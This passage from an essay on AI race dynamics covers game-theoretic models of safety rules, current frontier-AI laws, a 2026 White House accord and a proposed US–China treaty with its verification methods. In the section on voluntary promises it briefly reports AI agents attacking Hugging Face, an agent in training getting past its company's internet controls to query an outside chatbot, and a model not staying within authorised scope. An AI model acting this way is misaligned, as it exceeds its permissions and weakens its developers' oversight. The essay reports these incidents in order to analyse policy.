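In the first row, a one-sided rule lowers the risk because the runner-up is close behind and doesn't have to be very reckless to win. In the second row, the runner-up is further behind and has to be more reckless, so the rule raises the risk. The rule goes from lowering the risk to raising it at a lead of 0.45. The leader loses the race in both rows, which helps to explain why governments hesitate to bind their own companies. A government that cares mostly about winning will reject a one-sided rule even if the rule would make a disaster less likely.

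By contrast, the runner-up gets nothing at an enmity of 1 if the leader wins, however safely, so it has no reason to support a common floor. At an enmity of 0.5 and with the capabilities in the first row, it does best if the floor binds only the leader, which gives it almost 0.6, compared with 0.5 if the floor binds both and 0.3 without a rule.

Even a low safety floor helps in this model. If the rule requires 0.2, the leader in the first row already exceeds it at 0.3. But the runner-up can no longer go below 0.2, so the leader can raise its own safety to 0.5 without losing.

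A floor also removes most of the danger of teams knowing each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, the average risk without a floor is 67% when everyone knows everyone's capability and 50% when nobody knows anyone's, including their own. A floor of 0.9 that binds both teams lowers these risks to about 1% and 10%. The risk is now lower with full information because a leader that can see it is comfortably ahead takes full precautions, rather than staying at the minimum as it would without that information.

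These numbers assume that everyone obeys and that the regulator can measure safety. Nobody can measure the probability that an AGI will work as intended, so a real rule has to require things an inspector can check, such as particular tests or a period of testing. A developer might pass the tests with an unsafe model, and the actual minimum level of safety would then be lower than the legal one.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

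The race model assumes that each rival builds a whole system. In practice, one company often trains a general-purpose model and another adapts it, for example for hospitals. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied how a minimum safety standard affects two such companies in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*.

In the simplest version of their model, the creator first brings the technology to some level of safety, and then the specialist can raise it further. Each pays the square of the safety it adds. Customers pay an amount equal to the final level of safety, and the two companies share this revenue. If they share it equally, the formulas give:

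| | Safety added by the creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Creator must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the creator knows that the law will make the specialist reach 0.49, so it stops spending on safety and leaves that work to the specialist. The final product is slightly less safe than without a rule, and the specialist loses nearly all its profit. With an equal split, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. A floor of 0.38 would lower the final safety by almost a quarter.

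In the third row, the rule binds both companies strongly, and both earn more than they did without it. An unenforced agreement could not have produced this result, because once the creator had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 (0.313 instead of 0.25), leaving the creator with only 0.125. The creator would expect this and not make the investment. Laufer and colleagues call the rule a commitment device and suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

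The paper proves that for any split in which both companies get part of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist will backfire, and that some pair of slightly higher floors will benefit both companies. The proofs cover only the version in which the companies invest in safety alone. In a numerical example with three specialists, where the companies also invest in performance, a floor on the specialists lowered safety for two of the three, while a floor on the creator alone raised it slightly for all three.

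The two companies in the model are partners, not racing rivals, and the model leaves out harm to outsiders. So it doesn't show that weak rules make a race worse, and in the race calculation above a weak floor helped. The results differ because a partner can leave safety work to the other partner, while a rival has to respond to how reckless the other one is. In practice, it matters whom a law binds. If it put duties only on the hospitals and banks that use a frontier model, the company that trained the model might do less safety work.

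### When regulation helps and when it restrains too much

Both calculations treat more safety as better. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) examine when developers would be better off without a rule. Their model has a hundred developers, who meet in pairs and gradually copy whichever behaviour earns the most. A developer that ignores safety works faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned.

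Suppose the race is short, the prize is large, and an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Let 1 be what each developer earns per unit of time when both are safe. If we ignore the small payments along the way, a safe developer earns nothing against an unsafe one, and the other payoffs depend on the risk of a setback:

| Risk of a setback | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | What developers learn to do | What pays them best together |
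|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 | Ignore safety | Ignore safety |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.6 | Ignore safety | Be safe |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.15 | Be safe | Be safe |

A rule helps only in the middle row, where developers' own choices leave them worse off than a rule would. With this speed advantage, that "dilemma zone" covers risks from 33% to 78%. In general it runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s), where s is the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one. At higher risks developers act safely without a rule, and at lower risks a rule makes them worse off.

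The dilemma zone contains both of the games that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discussed. At a risk of 60%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer does better by ignoring safety whatever its rival does. At 70%, it is an assurance game. Ignoring safety against a safe rival has a payoff of only 0.9, so each developer would be safe if it could count on the other to be safe too. The imaginary developers still drift into ignoring safety, because a safe developer gets nothing if its rival ignores safety.

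Han and colleagues also found that the dilemma zone grows as more teams join a short race. With many teams, at least one is likely to ignore safety and win, so fewer races can be left unregulated. In a very long race, regular income matters more than the final prize, and developers are mostly careful. Some are more careful than is good for the group, so less monitoring gives better results in the model.

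The low-risk zone, where a rule does harm, depends on two assumptions that fit AGI badly. The first is that payoffs are measured per unit of time, so finishing early counts as a benefit. If only the size of the prize mattered, two unsafe developers facing a 20% risk would each earn 0.8 instead of 1, and the zone would disappear. The second is that a setback hurts only the developers. The paper's supplement lets racing teams share the damage but leaves out the public's losses. Someone who fears that AGI could kill everyone would want a rule at risks far below 33%.

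### Promises with penalties

To act only in the dilemma zone, a regulator would have to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme that doesn't need this knowledge. Developers may promise each other to be safe, and only those that break a promise face a penalty, so a developer that never made one isn't penalized however it acts.

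A promise takes effect only if both sides make it. If one side breaks it, the other side or an outside institution slows the violator down. In the main examples, an unsafe developer works at a speed of 1.5 and the penalty subtracts 1 from that, leaving the violator at half the speed of a safe developer. A rival that imposes the penalty also loses 0.3 or 1 of its own speed, depending on the version.

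The scheme works because developers willing to promise are careful only with partners that promise too. They ignore safety against everyone else, so a developer that refuses to promise can't exploit their caution. In the simulations, when the danger was low, most developers refused to promise and took risks. When it was moderate, most promised, kept their word and punished cheats. When it was high, they were careful anyway.

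Han and colleagues compared promises to be safe with punishing every unsafe developer. When punishment was strong and put little burden on the punisher, developers became too careful in the low-risk zone. When it put a heavy burden on the punisher, many developers stayed unsafe in the dilemma zone. Promises did better in both cases, and the results were similar when an institution did the punishing. But when the penalties for breaking a promise were weak, some developers promised to be safe and then weren't.

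The paper's abstract claims good outcomes in every conceivable scenario in a short race. That is too strong, because the model keeps the earlier model's assumptions about speed and private setbacks. The scheme also depends on a threat that is unpleasant for AGI, since a careful developer has to become reckless whenever a rival refuses to promise. Legal contracts are meant to enforce the promises, but a contract between competing AI companies to slow each other down could break antitrust law. An institution with legal authority would avoid that problem, but it would look much more like a regulator.

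Neither model is based on real data. In 2026, Han and colleagues still listed as a question for future research which rules can steer AI development towards safety.

### Floors and disclosure in current law

Most of the laws that now apply to frontier developers require them to publish or report what they do, but let them decide how much safety is enough.

| | When it applies | Floor or disclosure? | Does it limit speed? |
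|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | A floor, but of uncertain height | Not directly, though regulators can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Disclosure | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Disclosure, plus independent audits | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Disclosure | No |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting a minimum safety standard. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover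 or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty to reduce risks binds every developer that sells such a model in the EU, but the Act doesn't define how low the risk must be, so the strictness of the standard depends on how the Commission uses its powers.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Audits make it harder for a company to depart from its published framework, so rivals have more reason to trust what it publishes. That could help in an assurance game even without a minimum safety standard.

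New York's RAISE Act covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework, register with a new state office called DIGIT, and issue a report when they release a new model. Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone could soon die or be seriously hurt. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that a company must have put its framework into practice, so the law can hold the company to a standard it wrote itself.

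One of the duties applies to models before release. Every three months, large developers must send DIGIT a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* defines a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Reporting on internal use matters for racing because companies increasingly use unreleased models to build the next ones. DIGIT would learn about a dangerous model while the company was still using it internally, but the duty only requires the company to report.

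According to the governor's announcement, EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, New York can seek penalties for missing reports and false statements of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $3 million in about 24 minutes. The EU's maximum fine on that revenue would be nearly $2 billion. New York's fines don't punish early release, and they are far too small to cancel out the gain from it.

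New York may go further. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state is considering requiring "kill switches" that could isolate or shut down an out-of-control advanced model. Such a rule would limit the damage from some accidents without making anyone build more slowly.

### What Congress may add

A federal law could bind all American developers at once. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that Trahan proposed in November to override only weaker state laws and let stricter ones stand. This approach,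 called "floor preemption", sets a minimum for state laws. It would set a minimum level of safety for developers only if the federal duties themselves required one.

Trahan's version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte, a Republican, has not yet signed on to the changes, and that Trahan may go ahead without him after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Audits of recursive self-improvement would examine the activity most likely to speed up the race, but would not in themselves limit it. A proposal from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, would go further by letting the government halt the deployment of AI models with catastrophic risks.

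### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary scheme. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to four things:

- It will set up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team will check that the controls work.
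- An external auditor or evaluator will check them independently.
- A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes any problems.

The accord covers training as well as deployment, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. It also states that turning the steps into law over time "may make sense". But it doesn't set a level of risk at which a company must stop, or a penalty for ignoring its auditor. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory framework.

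On 3 December, officials met the companies and agreed on dates, according to the White House list in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but each company sets its own standards, so six companies could all meet the deadline with different levels of safety.

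The accord resembles the promises in Han and colleagues' model but has no penalties, and weak penalties let cheats into that model. It may still do some good if the companies are in an assurance game, because each can see whether the others have hired auditors and set up committees. That would depend on how much the auditors publish. WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. In the same report, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, argued that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.

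Another weakness is that the accord doesn't cover every developer. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Chinese developers are outside the accord too. A company that slowed down because of the accord would be in the same position as the leader under the one-sided rule above.

### Can governments write good rules in time?

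New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it in December and signed the final amendments in March 2026, and its duties begin in January 2027. The leading developers replaced their best models several times in those 19 months. A law can partly make up for this delay by leaving the details to an agency that can change them faster, and New York has given DIGIT's parent department the power to write rules. The speed of AI is also an argument against blocking new rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year ban on new state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

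Fixed thresholds for computing power go out of date especially quickly. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 falls below both the EU's threshold and New York's, although it roughly matched Grok 4, and even GPT-5 may fall below New York's. If a real minimum safety standard used the same thresholds, it would bind some leading developers and miss some just behind them. Regulators could add capability tests, but they would then need to test models that nobody had yet told them about.

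A second worry is that the companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted the White House accord that his company then signed. As with the antitrust exemption, one fear is that strict rules will be more than small companies can afford. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argued that conflicting state laws are hardest on smaller businesses. New York and California address this by applying the heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Exempting smaller developers from those duties protects competition, but it would also weaken a minimum safety standard if a small developer could build something dangerous.

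Recent US cases suggest that capture can also produce weak rules. Fiefia's own bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House wrote to Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there after passing a House committee without dissent (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its broader AI law with one based on notices after xAI and the Justice Department sued (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). A company's support for a rule is no better evidence of its motives than the request for an antitrust exemption was. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a company can want common safety rules for selfish reasons.

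Companies might also leave. Schruers warned that some services could withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. But New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters, so a developer could not avoid it by moving an office to Texas while keeping its New York customers. The EU's rules work in a similar way. This gives companies that depend on sales a strong incentive to comply, because giving up a large market would usually cost more. The incentive is weak for a military programme or a developer that keeps its best model for internal use in another country.

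The last objection is that officials don't understand frontier AI well enough to regulate it. Han and colleagues' models give this some support, since a regulator that misjudges the risk can restrain the wrong race. States also struggle to hire people whom AI companies want. New York has set up an independent centre at Binghamton University to evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, a small fraction of what Anthropic alone is paying Accenture.

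Disclosure laws partly answer this objection. A government that doesn't yet know what minimum standard to set can start by making companies report their incidents and risk assessments, then use what it learns to set one later. In a fast race, there may not be enough time for this. Officials can also rely on auditors' expertise, as Illinois will. Under the White House accord, however, each company hires its own auditor and can replace one that finds too many problems.

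## Whether a deal or a rule would be kept

Companies can replace auditors they dislike, and governments can leave treaties or cheat on them. A member of a joint project could also cheat, by sending some of its researchers to the shared laboratory and keeping others in a secret one at home, where they could use whatever the member had learned from the project. A company subject to a minimum safety standard could run its riskiest training in a data centre that the regulator doesn't know about. In both cases, the cheater gains most if everyone else stays careful.

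### When cheating pays

Two self-interested developers can have good reason to keep a deal that nobody enforces, if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose they face the same choice round after round, and that once either of them breaks the deal, the other never cooperates again. Three payoffs matter:

- T, the temptation, is what a developer gets in a round if it breaks the deal while its rival keeps it.
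- R, the reward, is what each gets if both keep it.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets if neither keeps it.

Let w be the weight a developer puts on the future, so that a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth w now. Keeping the deal forever is worth R/(1 − w). Breaking it brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Keeping the deal is at least as good as breaking it if

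w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, a developer that cheats gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so the threshold is 0.5. With these payoffs, a developer with a weight of 0.9 can expect 30 from keeping the deal and 14 from breaking it. The payoffs of companies A and B in the first example (4, 3 and 2) give the same threshold.

But a race to AGI may end. If it has a probability q of ending after each round, the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.9(1 − q). With a 10% chance of ending, the weight is 0.81 and the deal holds, but with a 50% chance it is 0.45 and both developers do better by cheating. The deal stops holding at about 44%. A deal that has lasted for years can therefore collapse when a decisive win seems near, even if nobody's values or opinion of the danger have changed. Kapelko's plan to exclude cheaters from future deals fails at the same point.

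The temptation to cheat probably also grows near the end of the race. If one round of cheating might win the whole race, T could be 20 instead of 5. That would raise the threshold to 0.89, and even a 10% chance of the race ending would be enough to break the deal.

Catching cheats quickly helps a lot because it shortens the rounds. Suppose the race has a 50% chance of ending each year. If a cheat can go unnoticed for a year, the weight from one round to the next is 0.45 and the deal fails. If inspectors would notice within a month, each round lasts a month, the weight is about 0.94, and the deal holds easily.

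Inspectors don't have to catch every breach. With the original payoffs, if a cheat keeps collecting 5 until someone notices, the chance of catching them in each round has to be at least (1 − w)/w. This is 11% when the weight w is 0.9, 23% when it is 0.81 and 67% when it is 0.6, so inspectors have to be better at catching cheats when the end of the race seems nearer.

A law works differently, because a fine lowers T. If the expected fine exceeds 2, a developer does better by obeying even in the last round, however little it cares about the future. But the fine only works if someone can collect it, and a company that had just built AGI might be able to pay or ignore any penalty. Near the end, a regulator would therefore need the power to stop a training run as well as to punish it afterwards. States have no regulator above them, so a treaty between the United States and China has to rely more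 on the repeated game.

All of this assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each side gains more from mutual cooperation (R) than from defecting while the other cooperates (T), so inspectors are useful mainly for showing each side that the other is complying.

### The record of voluntary promises

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. OpenAI had already warned in its 2018 charter that it would publish less because of safety and security, but it had not given competition as a reason.

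In the same charter, OpenAI pledges that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has never invoked the pledge. It decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, so it can keep racing without clearly breaking its word.

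A promise is easier to check if it includes a number. In 2023, OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the team never received this computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the 2013 race model predicts, since the leader in that model can be only as careful as its lead allows. The new policy may be a more honest description of what Anthropic would have done anyway, but it offers the least restraint in a close race, when restraint matters most.

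OpenAI's conduct in August and September 2026 is better evidence that a company will sometimes slow down on its own. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, Axios reported on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the company's internet controls and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

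These pauses delayed OpenAI and probably cost it money. But they all followed failures in its own systems, and the first ones were short. The company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run.

OpenAI's rivals slowed some of their work. Anthropic, which had also had security incidents, said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. But while OpenAI was holding back, Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

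Those releases don't show whether anyone took advantage of the pauses, because companies finish most of the work on a model well before they announce it. Outsiders would need to know how much each company was training in those weeks, and the companies don't publish that. OpenAI therefore could not easily have told whether its rivals were matching its restraint, which makes such restraint harder to repeat.

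### A treaty written for governments that don't trust each other

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that does not depend on its members trusting each other to comply. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want as many other countries as possible to join.

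The draft limits training by the number of operations:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Developers could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. The upper limit is the same as MAGIC's and slightly below what DeepSeek used for R1. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's abilities rather than the computing used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

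The draft also bans research that would make the limits useless. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and could then be built without approval. The ban covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases, could continue.

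To enforce all this, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft uses Nvidia's H100 AI chip as its unit of computing power. Anyone with more than 16 H100s' worth, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Hobbyists could therefore carry on, but serious developers could not hide for long.

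Governments would start with the largest sites, because those are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. Under the timetable in an appendix, they would monitor every cluster above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth day and above 100 by the hundredth, and would have two years for the smallest. The treaty text allows only 120 days for all of them, so an honest country that followed the appendix's timetable would be in breach.

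#### What happens to a cheat

A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. It can also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the coalition's Executive Council calling for the inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

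This procedure has a serious gap. The council must approve a challenge inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The treaty that bans chemical weapons lets members demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no member has ever used that right.

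For the two countries that matter most, the draft therefore depends on their own spies and on the threat of force. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the council to agree. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The target promises not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

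Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent. This may work against a small country. But between two nuclear powers, the target of an air strike seems unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate. A government that doubted its rival would dare to strike might risk cheating.

The rules for leaving the treaty have the same problem. A country must give a year's notice and, before it leaves, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. A government leaving in order to race would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest stronger barriers, such as switches that let countries disable each other's chips, but don't include them in the draft treaty.

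#### What the treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. The world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak secrets. Governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing, although the researchers think a race to superintelligence is more likely to end in tyranny. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid them.

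Scher and colleagues also admit that neither government is worried enough to sign. Their case for the treaty rests on the belief that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A government that shared this belief would have little reason to cheat, and they describe the incentive to cheat as illusory. Inspections would then mostly have to reassure people, but they would have to catch cheating by a government that thought the risk was 0.1%.

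### What inspectors could check today

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, including MIRI's, and examines where enforcement would fail first as dangerous training came to need less computing power. It concludes that governments could control chips they know about and follow new ones from the factory, but would become unable to find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants such agreements to succeed, so their pessimism about hidden chips is more convincing than it would be from an opponent.

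Chips that inspectors know about are the easiest to check. Inspectors can sit in the data centre, watch it with tamper-proof cameras, and measure its power use and network traffic. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, they can have them switched off.

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies make them. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make almost all of these chips, and three firms make the special memory. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether this is technically possible, leaving aside legal, commercial and national objections. Taiwan's position alone would make negotiations difficult, and China is building its own supply chain.

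Hidden chips are harder to find. Satellites can reliably spot data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment, if they use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones start to look like other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public sources to locate the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Intelligence agencies could do better, but MIRI's researchers estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

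By MIRI's figures, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would reach the treaty's upper limit in 12 days, and satellites might well miss the building. At the same speed, the site would need about two years to match Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the computing that went into GPT-5. A site with 10,000 H100s would need about 11 weeks. A small hidden site could therefore break the treaty quickly, but it would take much longer to build a frontier model unless its owners had better algorithms than today's.

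Better chips would also make secret data centres easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, so after three years a 10-megawatt building could do four times as much computing. It also notes that some aircraft carriers' reactors produce more than the 130 megawatts needed to run 100,000 H100s. A government could therefore run a large secret site off the power grid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that inspectors would struggle to find underwater data centres, and suggests checking building plans for hidden rooms.

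Research is the hardest thing to check. Scher's 2026 paper cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these improvements took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The treaty Scher helped to draft would let anyone own twice that much computing power without monitoring. He knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters.

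Scher replies that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier need bigger and more visible tests. He adds that most people obey the law. He guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its present level, but calls this speculative. He also expects AI systems to do much of the research before any such treaty takes effect. Anyone can copy such a system, and a small one may run on a home computer, so inspectors might find it harder to spot than a human researcher.

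Scher lists 28 ways to check research. Some could start soon, including interviews, legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers, and auditors who work full-time inside AI companies. Others are not ready or may be undesirable. The list includes lie detectors, though he notes that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening people.

| What inspectors need to do | Possible with present methods | What still needs development |
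|---|---|---|
| Find large data centres | Satellite images, power use, sales records | Ways to find well-hidden sites, such as those under water |
| Find clusters below about 1,000 H100s | Sales records, tip-offs, searches | A method that finds them reliably |
| Follow new chips | Inspectors at a few factories | Safeguards for when small secret factories become feasible |
| Check what known chips are doing | Inspectors, cameras, switching chips off | Secure chips that report on their own use |
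| Check research | Interviews, whistleblowers, resident auditors | Trustworthy automatic reviews of code, and a way to detect small experiments |

"Possible" here means that the methods exist, not that anyone has set up the system. The most useful advance would be a way to check chips remotely, so that foreign inspectors would not have to live in data centres. Present chips are too easy for a determined government to tamper with, and Scher and colleagues expect secure ones to take two to five years to develop. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another approach, a device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster so that both sides can check it later. The device is still a schematic design, and it does nothing about undeclared chips.

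### What each remedy lets others see

Members of a joint project learn a lot about each other's abilities. A researcher who spends two years there learns how the models work, which experiments failed and which tricks saved computing power, and takes that knowledge home. MacAskill's split weights would make a finished model harder to steal, but they wouldn't stop researchers from leaving with what they had learned. If the project later broke up, its members would start the new race closer in ability than before. In the 2013 model, that makes a race more dangerous unless the members also trust each other more.

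Members would learn much less from the project about what other members do elsewhere. They might notice if a country sent weaker researchers, since Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. But to find a secret laboratory, they would need the same satellites, sales records and whistleblowers that treaty enforcers would need.

An inspection can check a developer's conduct without revealing its capabilities. Scher suggests, for example, that an AI could read a company's code and tell human inspectors only whether the code contained a banned method. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the company had shown the AI all its code and had not found a way to fool it.

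The MIRI treaty would expose more of a developer's work. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show the coalition's technical staff all of its training code and data, and give them copies of the model on request. The staff would pass everything they learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. But inspectors could not take data away, and other countries would not get access to the model itself. The runs would also be well below today's frontier and use methods the coalition had already approved, so there would be less to steal than in a joint project building the world's best AI.

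Inspections would still meet resistance, especially where they are most needed. Armies and intelligence agencies would not want foreigners in their data centres. The treaty allows sensitive sites to have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring, but a secret project would probably be at one of those sites. Companies would worry about trade secrets. Researchers would also dislike some of Scher's suggestions, such as monitoring software on their work computers, and an employee who resents the inspectors may be less willing to tell them about a hidden project.

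### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The two governments whose cooperation the treaty needs have begun to talk. After President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly on timing. The White House promised the next exchange by November, while China's State Council promised it in November. The Americans call the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

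On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sharing test methods would be a small version of the pooled safety work that rival companies already do. It might make both countries' models safer without slowing either country down.

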